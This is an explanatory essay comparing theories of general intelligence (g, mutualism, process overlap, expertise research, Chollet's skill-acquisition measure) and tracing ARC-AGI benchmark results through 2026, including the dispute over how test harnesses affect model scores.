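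The theory's weak point is its list of executive processes. Kovacs and Conway report that tests meant to measure these processes often correlate weakly with one another, and that studies differ on how many there are. Unless researchers can say in advance which processes a test uses, they can explain almost any correlation afterwards by assuming the right overlap between the processes that tests use.

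Some defenders of g see no conflict. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) claims process overlap theory as support for g. The two sides are close if g means "one or a few properties of the brain", as in the cautious version of the single-cause view. They still disagree about whether there is one such property or several independent ones, and whether people use a single ability to solve both a vocabulary question and a rotation puzzle.

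### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these models can fit a table of correlations equally well, so choosing between them requires other kinds of evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Researchers have looked for one in the brain without success. One of the better candidates, the condition of the white matter that connects brain regions, explains about 10% of the variance in g. Simple laboratory tasks usually correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, though inspection time correlates more strongly. Kovacs and Conway cite research by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who found that simple tasks each correlated with g but not with one another, which suggests that g has several independent sources. Fluid ability correlates almost perfectly with g in statistical models, but it is itself a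 factor that researchers extract from tests, so the correlation doesn't identify a cause.

Tests in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, and infants' scores on different tests correlate only weakly. Mutualism predicts both findings, because in that model abilities start out independent and their final levels don't depend on where they started. But van der Maas and colleagues' simulation of a single cause also produced correlations that grew with age, so the lack of a strong general factor in infants does little to refute a single cause. Finding one would count against mutualism. Later development could be more revealing, because mutualism allows the general factor to strengthen and then weaken, whereas the simulated single cause only strengthened it. But a review of more than 50 studies found support for nearly every pattern, including no change.

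Evidence from brain damage counts against the idea that people use a single ability for every task. Damage sometimes ruins a person's ability to solve either vocabulary or rotation problems and spares the other, which could not happen if the person solved both with the same ability. Frontal lobe damage can severely impair fluid reasoning while leaving acquired knowledge intact. Kovacs and Conway concede that a defender of a general ability could attribute such cases to specific abilities below g. In one study of brain-damaged patients, damage to certain frontal and parietal regions was associated with a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, compared with one point for the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain, and each of those regions contributed independently. Several processes located in particular regions would explain this better than one general ability or elements scattered at random.

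Brain scans also make it more plausible that different mental tasks share processes. In a 2013 study, people did seven tasks, including verbal memory, spatial memory and mental arithmetic, and the tasks activated overlapping frontal and parietal areas within each person's brain. But activity in an area does not show that the area limits performance.

Researchers can check mutualism more directly by testing the same children repeatedly. If mutualism is right, then among children who reason equally well, those with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and good reasoning should also speed up vocabulary growth. Cattell's investment theory predicts mainly the second effect. Researchers have reported two-way effects between some pairs of skills, such as vocabulary and reading. These findings show that some skills help each other grow, but mutualism explains the whole positive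 manifold only if such effects are strong enough across all abilities, and nobody has measured whether they are.

### How an index can predict

Thomson's model shows that a total score can predict better than any single test without a general ability behind it, although defenders of g argue that a mere summary should not predict school results, job performance and health as well as g does. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the elements in the model, and a job draws on 60% of them, each test correlates with job performance at √(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.55. The total of the ten tests correlates with job performance at 0.74, because it covers more of the elements that the job requires. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore accept the use of g for prediction, provided that nobody takes it for a single process.

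The distinction matters more when someone wants to change the outcome. If g is a cause, raising it will improve performance everywhere. But if it is an index, a teacher has to find out which abilities are holding each student back, because two students with the same score may need different help. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) therefore treats IQ as an index of specific abilities.

### What carries over to machines

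Each of the three mechanisms depends on a human trait that engineers need not reproduce. Thomson's mechanism requires different tasks to draw on the same elements, but an engineer can build a chess program and a translation program with no parts in common and sell them as one system. Under mutualism, skills correlate because they develop together, but a developer can train a system heavily on one skill and leave out the others. Executive bottlenecks matter in people because human attention and working memory are limited. A machine with different limits might fail for other reasons, and its failures on one task might be of little use in predicting its performance on another.

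The same test may measure something different in a machine than in a person. Kovacs and Conway describe a matrix puzzle that can be solved only by telling colours apart. Colour vision contributes nothing to the differences in scores among people with normal sight, who all see the colours well enough, but it could account for much of the difference among people with impaired colour vision. If AI systems vary widely in how well they read images, the differences in their scores on a visual puzzle may mostly reflect that, although the puzzle is a good test of reasoning in people.

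AI systems' scores may still correlate, but possibly for reasons that don't apply to humans. Krakauer distinguishes correlations that come from a shared mechanism, such as a common design, from those that come from overlapping training data or from newer models being better at everything. Only a shared mechanism would resemble a general ability, but a table of positive correlations looks much the same in all three cases.

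## The view that skill is specific and human intelligence is specialised

Spearman and his critics disagreed about why people's skills correlate. Psychologists who study experts have been more interested in how far one skill can grow without the others, and they hold that high skill consists mostly of knowledge and methods specific to one field. Some AI researchers make a different claim, that human intelligence is not general at all because humans can learn only a small range of tasks well. Both claims cast doubt on whether one brilliant performance shows general intelligence, but one could be true without the other. If ordinary people could master almost any field with enough practice, human learning would be very general even though each skill was specific.

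### A student who could repeat 80 digits

Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, attribute expertise mainly to acquired skills and physical adaptations rather than innate capacities. Elite performers start very young and practise intensively for more than a decade. This practice can give them skills that get around basic limits on working memory.

Anders Ericsson had seen this happen in a student named Steve Faloon, whom he and William Chase recruited at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. Ericsson later wrote in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* (Nautilus) that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have found. Chase and Ericsson (1980) explain in *Skilled Memory* that they wanted a beginner because researchers who study existing experts can't tell how much initial ability mattered, since people with less of it may have given up long before.

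Faloon's memory and intelligence were average for a college student. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. His average span started at 7 digits. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reported a span of 38 digits after about six months and 70 after eighteen. *Skilled Memory* gives a final span of about 80, and *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) gives 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

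For the first four days, Faloon repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped, because he had started to turn groups of digits into running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that made no sense as times. For example, 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man.

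Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by changing the digits, or by giving him something else to do before he could answer.

| What the experimenters did | Usual span at the time | Span in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose digits that did not form running times | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| Chose digits that all formed running times | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| Made him recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recall | 20.6 | 16.3 |
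| Made him copy shapes for 20 seconds before recall | 25.7 | 26.5 |

The first two results show that his performance depended on the running times. Reciting the alphabet made him forget little more than the last group of digits, which he was still repeating to himself, so he must already have moved the earlier groups into long-term memory.

The codes alone could not have taken Faloon to 80 digits, because someone who can hold seven items, each a group of four digits, should get stuck at 28. He went further by planning in advance how to divide a list into groups and how to arrange those groups into larger ones. Another student in the project invented an elaborate code of dates and times of day but never planned her groups, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

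After Faloon had practised for three months, Chase and Ericsson switched him from digits to consonants. His span fell to about six, which is ordinary, so his digit span no longer indicated how well he could remember other things. Chase and Ericsson concluded that he had not enlarged his short-term memory. He never coded more than five digits as one unit or kept more than four units in a cluster.

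Other people have achieved similar results. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average spans who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits after training based on Chase and Ericsson's theory. Skill with digits can be even narrower. In *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, Hu, Ericsson and colleagues studied Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi. He excels at memorising digits when he can study them at his own pace, but his digit span is normal.

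So an exceptional memory is not necessary for an exceptional memory skill. A study of one person can't show whether general ability affects how quickly someone acquires such a skill. Faloon also invented a good method for an unfamiliar problem, an ability that intelligence tests are supposed to measure. When the experimenters gave him digits that did not fit his code, he adapted within the session. He remembered 564, which is not a valid time, as 6:04 plus the fact that he had converted it. A less inventive student might have stayed at Faloon's four-day limit, but teaching can make up for a lack of inventiveness. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's system to another runner, who was ahead of Faloon's learning curve after about 75 hours.

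### Experts at the racetrack

Repeating digits is an odd task with an unusually convenient trick, whereas reasoning about uncertain events looks much more like what people mean by intelligence. A gap between skill and intelligence would therefore be more surprising there. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker claim to have found such a gap among regular racegoers, some of whom had low IQ scores but used extremely complex reasoning to pick winners. The reasoning is complex because the racegoer has to weigh many facts together. For example, a slow time in a horse's last race might matter less if the track was muddy, and even less if the horse was also stuck on the outside.

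*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) summarises a 1986 study in which Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker compared 14 experts at handicapping (judging horses' chances from information available before a race) with 16 non-experts. The experts' mean IQ was 100.8 and the non-experts' was 99.3. Both are close to the population average of 100, so people clearly did not need a high IQ to become experts.

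The comparison is much weaker evidence that IQ makes no difference. If IQs in each group varied as much as they do in the population, the experts' true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 points below the non-experts' to 13 points above it. Even if the averages were equal, the cleverest experts could still have been the best ones. Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry re-analysed the data in 1988 to check this. Among the experts, IQ correlated at 0.35 with how often they picked the top horse, or 0.59 after a correction for unreliable measurement. Among the non-experts, the correlation was −0.25, or −0.42 after correction.

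Detterman and Spry's result casts doubt on the claim that IQ is irrelevant, but it is no firmer than the original. With 14 people, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true one between about −0.2 and 0.7. The range for the non-experts is about −0.7 to 0.3, so both groups could easily have had a true correlation of zero. Hambrick and colleagues say the finding would need replication in a larger sample.

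In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn repeat Ceci's earlier claim that people's ability to do complex mental tasks in real life does not depend on IQ. They qualify it by adding that such knowledge does not carry over to an unfamiliar setting until someone points out the similarity. This fits the idea that skill is specific, but it also gives general ability a possible role. A person who notices the similarity without help can use an old skill on a new problem, and intelligence tests contain many problems that reward noticing similarities.

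A much larger Finnish study does not resolve the dispute, because it did not measure how well people bet. University of Eastern Finland's *Men from Finland with higher IQ more likely to bet* reports that researchers linked the military IQ tests of more than 15,000 men to their online gambling records and found that those with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses. If more intelligent people are more drawn to the racetrack, regular racegoers are a selected group, and a comparison among them may not hold for everyone else.

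Hambrick and colleagues describe two brain-imaging studies of elite players of the board game Go, known in Korean as Baduk. The players' mean IQ was about 93, roughly 8 points below that of the comparison groups. But each study had fewer than 20 players, and they averaged over a year less education than the comparison groups. Larger samples usually show a modest positive relation between cognitive ability and skill in a game. One meta-analysis of chess, for example, found an average correlation of 0.22.

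Research on expertise therefore provides good evidence that people of ordinary ability can become remarkably skilled in one field and gain little elsewhere, but the evidence that general ability has no influence on skill is poor. If skill were wholly specific, "AGI" could only mean a long list of separate skills, and someone would have to test a system on each of them before relying on it.

### The claim that people are not general

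Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the neural network pioneer LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense, so AI researchers should stop using it as their model of generality. They accept that people can do a wide range of things, and that a person can train for medicine, mathematics or plumbing. But they think it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then cite humans as the best example of it.

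Goldfeder and colleagues argue that natural selection made people good at what mattered for survival in the physical world, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for computers, whereas chess is hard for us and easy for computers. AI researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that we mistake our specialities for generality because we can't perceive our blind spots. For instance, some animals find their way by echolocation, which people do poorly at best.

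The problem with this argument is that people learn many skills that evolution did not prepare them for, such as reading, flying aircraft and turning digits into running times. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. For that to be true, the range must include whatever abilities people reuse when they learn to read or fly, and a range that wide is close to what most people mean by general.

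Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example of human limits. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. This is a fair point about how well humans can perform a task, but it has less bearing on the range of tasks they can perform. For example, a student who comes second in every subject may still be the most versatile student in the school.

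### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

The mathematical part of the argument relies on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it as showing that no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best for every problem. More precisely, all methods, including foolish ones, do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

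Suppose, for example, that a forecaster sees whether it rained on each of three days and has to guess the weather on the fourth. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible four-day records. Whatever happened on the first three days, exactly two records fit, one with rain on the fourth day and one without. A forecaster who always predicts the same weather as the day before will be right in 8 of the 16 records. So will one who always predicts the opposite, or who uses any other rule. Similarly, in search, if every way of hiding prizes in a row of boxes counts equally, no order of opening the boxes finds the prizes sooner on average, provided that nobody opens a box twice.

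In real weather, some of the 16 records are more likely than others. If each day has an 80% chance of matching the one before, the first forecaster will be right 80% of the time and the second 20%. Counting every record equally means assuming that a coin toss decides each day's weather, so the past carries no information about the future. In such a world nobody could learn anything, and a specialist in weather would do no better than a generalist.

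Nearly all of the problems in the average are like this. A year's weather, for example, can be written as 365 digits, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry. No code can shorten more than about one in 500 of the possible records by ten digits or more, because there are too few strings that short to give each record its own. Almost every record is therefore noise, with no pattern for a learner to find. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, but this would be true of any learner, and most of what people miss in this way is not worth knowing.

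The theorem rules out a system that learns well on every problem, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right to call any definition of AGI that demands one infeasible. It also supports their narrower point that a learner does well only when its assumptions suit the problems it meets. But a single set of assumptions could suit a great many real problems, for instance that causes come before effects, or that nearby things tend to be similar. The theorem can't establish how many, because that depends on what the world is like.

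Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources, and this argument is easier to apply to real systems. A learner with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and with infinitely many tasks the share for each falls to zero. They therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting the structures than a specialist such as AlphaFold, a program that greatly improved those predictions.

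This assumes that tasks have little in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 5 hours of shared groundwork and 5 hours of its own. Ten specialists need 100 hours in total, while one generalist needs 55 because they do the groundwork only once. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it sends each task to a specialised part of itself. That system would still have to decide where each task goes. Participants in a 2026 working group on AGI made a related point. Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), which reports their discussion, lists working out how tasks fit together as one of the dimensions of human intelligence.

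### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, a term from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk claim only that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. On this view, a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable.

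Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, but they think such equivalence would hardly matter, because people have finite time, memory and attention. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person following the same procedure on paper takes a minute for each. The person can in principle do whatever the program does, but one second of its work would take them almost two years without sleep, so no one would ever finish a game that way.

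Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument on this point. An old pocket computer could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. But their standard is just as far from ordinary usage, because under it, people count as narrow for failing at problems that are mostly noise. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean that a person can learn a great variety of useful things in a realistic amount of time, and neither side has measured how great that variety is.

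### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They judge a system by how fast it acquires a new skill, and it need not have all these skills at once.

They reject existing definitions of AGI for failing one of three requirements: the goal should be feasible, the definition should be consistent with its use of the word "general", and researchers should be able to measure progress towards the goal. They think definitions based on what humans can do fail the second requirement because humans aren't general. They acknowledge that their proposal is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.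 They differ from him mainly in refusing to call such a system general or to measure its progress against humans.

A system that can learn to beat humans at any human task still needs an extraordinarily broad capacity to learn. The argument from limited resources does not count against such a capacity. One copy of the system could specialise in proteins and another in laundry, and neither would have to spend resources on the other's training. Both copies would have started with the same ability to learn, which most people would be happy to call general.

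The proposal also has trouble with the third requirement, because one system can adapt faster than another on some tasks and slower on others. Suppose system A learns a new board game in 1 hour and learns to fold shirts in 9, while system B takes 4 hours for each. B is faster on average, at 4 hours against 5. But if the board game counts three times as much as the shirts, A is faster, at 3 hours against 4. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise performance tests for needing an ever-growing list of tasks, and they think that measuring speed of adaptation avoids this, but the result still depends on how the tasks are weighted. They limit the tasks outside the human range to useful ones, but leave open how to decide what is useful. Speed also depends on what a system knew beforehand, as it did for the runner who learned to hear digits as race times.

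## The view that intelligence is the efficiency of acquiring skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. The definition includes prior knowledge because learners who start with useful knowledge need less practice, and a fair measure of learning has to allow for that. It treats skill as only the product of intelligence. A developer can give a system skill at almost any task by building in the right knowledge or training it on enough examples, but neither method makes the system better at learning anything else.

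### Buying skill

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got its skill from its programmers. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need something like the full range of human reasoning to play chess that well, because people plan, learn and weigh alternatives when they play. Deep Blue searched through possible moves instead. Its designers learned how to build a chess machine, but their methods were useful for little except similar board games.

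Training data can also substitute for general ability. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With unlimited examples it could play any video game well, yet examples of one game would never help it with another. He thought the AI systems of 2019 were not very different from this program. OpenAI Five, for instance, trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

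Chollet thinks we can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other skills. We can't safely infer the same about a machine, because it may have acquired its skill in some other way. On this view, skill and general intelligence correspond in people only because people have similar starting knowledge and limited time to practise.

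The case of Steve Faloon, who had average intelligence and learned to repeat 80 digits, doesn't contradict this. Nearly everybody has the learning ability that Chollet infers from skill. To compare two people's learning ability by their skill, we would also have to know how much each had practised and what each knew at the start.

### The formula

Chollet measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and call its length L. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

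intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ],

where

- the average covers a chosen scope, meaning the set of tasks that matter for the comparison;
- w is the value the examiner places on a task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it;
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course;
- G, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of L that someone would still have to write if they had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly;
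- P, the system's priors, is the fraction of L that the untrained system already supplies;
- E, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives in training, divided by L.

The sum covers only successful courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill half the time gets about half the credit. Information that a system has received but not absorbed counts as new when the system receives it again, which penalises slow learners.

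Suppose that L is 1,000 bits for some task. Systems A and B both start with 200 of those bits, and their lessons contain the other 800. A absorbs the lessons the first time. B goes through the same lessons four times before any of them sink in, and then performs exactly as well as A. The training cases leave half of the solution unwritten, so G is 0.5 for both. System C also performs as well as A, but only because its developers wrote the entire solution into it. If w and θ are both 1 and success is certain, the formula gives:

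| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Difficulty (G) | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same mark on a skill test. By Chollet's measure, A is more than three times as intelligent as B on this task. C had nothing left to work out, so its difficulty is zero and it shows no intelligence.

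The formula's least intuitive term is generalisation difficulty, which Chollet illustrates with points on a line labelled true or false. A learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The shortest program that fits past cases may therefore leave out information that later cases require. Generalisation difficulty is high for tasks where this happens a lot, and the formula gives more credit for learning them.

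No one can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The result also depends on the scope and on the values of w, which Chollet accepts are subjective. He agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He still uses the human range of tasks as the reference for "general". ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

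In practice, the formula helps examiners compare people and machines fairly. An examiner should choose tasks that both can learn, set a level of skill, make sure the test-takers start with similar knowledge, and then measure how much experience each one needs to reach that level. Equal starting knowledge is the hardest condition to meet. Chollet proposes using tasks that require only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes expecting objects to hold together and not vanish, recognizing that some things act on purpose, and understanding small numbers and elementary geometry.

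### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published his first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), along with the definition. It consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 worked examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result from scratch, with the right size and every cell correct. Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without training.

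These choices correspond to terms in the formula. A few examples per puzzle keep experience small, the restriction to core knowledge evens out priors, and a different rule in every puzzle keeps generalisation difficulty high. Chollet also withheld 200 of the puzzles so that developers could not solve them in advance and program in the answers.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the test's history. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. Most entries over the next three years copied this approach. In 2024, systems that trained briefly on each puzzle's examples during the test raised the best competition score to 53.5%. Ordinary language models did badly no matter how much data developers trained them on. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate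 steps before they answer, did much better from late 2024 on.

The early successes were expensive. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1. The earlier o3 preview cost about $200 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its puzzles combined several rules or steps, and people took about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier version. ARC Prize had tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure they were solvable. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In November, the winners of that year's competition reached 24% with a small model, at about $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

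ARC Prize bases its official scores on hidden puzzles. In November 2025 it added a certification programme with an independent panel of academics to audit the testing. The panel is a useful safeguard because five AI companies announced at the same time that they would sponsor ARC Prize's next test.

Hidden puzzles stop a system from memorising answers, but ARC Prize doubts that they were enough. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives one piece of evidence that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as plain tables of numbers, without naming the test or the colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning,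 which matches ARC's colour code. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. This doesn't show how much the exposure helped, but it makes a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 a poor measure of how well a system copes with something new.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks should differ substantially from the public examples, and on 25 March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. It made 25 of them public, uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 hidden for its competition. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts.

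The designers tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to check that nobody could get past the introductory level by luck.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level,

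level score = (human actions / system's actions)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. The human figure is close to the median among the people who finished the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose that a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + (4 × ¼) = 7 out of 15, or 47%.

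These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on both how many levels a system finishes and how many actions it takes. A system that finished every level but took five times as many actions as people on each would score only 4%, and ARC Prize stops a system that exceeds that limit. A score of 63% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from matching people on most levels and failing some of the later ones.

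ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

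The best AI score at the release was tiny. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put it at 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time the second-best of ten human players set the standard. ARC Prize's April paper uses the more lenient standard described above, and in it the best score at release is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the hidden games then rose very quickly:

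| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's own |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's own |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's own |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's own |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize ran both of the September tests, on the same 55 hidden games.

### The dispute over the harness

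A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model each screen, carries out the move it chooses, and controls how much of the past it can see on the next turn. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple. It gives every model the same short instruction to win the game, no tools, and any notes the model wrote for itself on earlier turns.

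OpenAI objected to this arrangement in July. Its models reason privately before they answer, and the standard harness deleted that reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as its own products do. With this version, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

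ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses. The Provider Adapter keeps a model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before each move. Four of them are:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
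|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Astra seems to have lost most of its points under the standard harness because it couldn't keep track of what it had worked out, not because it couldn't work it out.

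ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two tests, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two months.

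TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter gives the model a better memory of its own work, but no advice about the games. People who took the test could also remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so in that respect testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions they had. The adapter is also better than the standard harness for finding out what Astra can learn, though not for ranking models. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

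A harness that contains knowledge of particular games, however, raises a model's skill at those games without improving its ability to acquire new skills, as Chollet described. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

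Notes from another player have a similar effect. Agno, a software company, had a small Gemini model play public games and reported a score of 37.33. After the company gave the model notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the games, it scored 96.42. The notes raised the score by leaving the model less to learn, and hardly improved its ability to learn.

Harness scores on public games therefore mean little by themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a score of 95.3% for a harness that the foundation deliberately built with as much human insight as it could. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, later reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. If that result holds on hidden games with a harness that contains no strategies for them, poor memory was holding back Claude Opus 5 as well as Astra.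 The result needs independent confirmation because the company was reporting on its own product.

### Better learning, preparation or a narrow test

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had also said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. These statements are compatible, but neither establishes how much progress the scores represent. Astra may be a more efficient learner in general, its developers may have prepared it for this sort of game, or it may learn efficiently only on the narrow class of tasks in ARC-AGI-3.

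The best evidence for more efficient learning is how few actions Astra needed. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected systems to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. It now finds that a leading model either fails to grasp a game or, once it has grasped it, uses about as few actions as a person. In its notes, Astra recorded each object's position and each control's effect in a compact notation that it made up as it played. This looks like someone working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and it is hard to see how a stored list of answers could produce it for games that the developers had never seen.

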